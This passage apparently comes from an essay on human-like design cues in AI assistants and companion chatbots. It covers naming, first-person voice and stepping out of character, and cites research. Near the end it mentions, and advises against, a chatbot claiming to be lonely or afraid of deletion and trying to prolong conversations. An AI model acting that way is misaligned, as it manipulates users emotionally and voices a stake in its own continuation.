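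The bank could reasonably choose "Emma". Freire and colleagues describe research that recommends combining a few friendly cues with openness about what the system is, for example by giving the assistant a name and a button that explains it is software. But a human name did not help the financial adviser that Reani and colleagues tested, and it might make other attempts at warmth less effective. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, also cited in the review, empathetic language made a program seem more human when it introduced itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. The bank keeps "I" because "I'm not sure this fee applies to you" expresses doubt briefly and naturally. When the bank blocks a payment, the assistant writes "The bank has stopped this payment", so the customer knows whom to complain to.

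The companion keeps the most human-like cues because its users come for a character. Schwitzgebel and Sebo see nothing wrong with users mourning a companion as they would a character in a film or game, provided that their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. The company can help with three reminders that Jonathan Birch suggests, as summarised by Freire and colleagues: explaining the software before the first conversation; regularly inviting users to adjust the chatbot's personality, as in a role-playing game; and having it step out of character from time to time.

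Such interruptions might annoy users or upset those who value a consistent character, so the company should test them before making them frequent. It has less reason to hesitate over changing the chatbot's other behaviour. The chatbot shouldn't claim to be hungry, lonely or afraid of being deleted, except in a story the user has chosen. When someone says goodnight, it should say goodnight back without trying to prolong the conversation.
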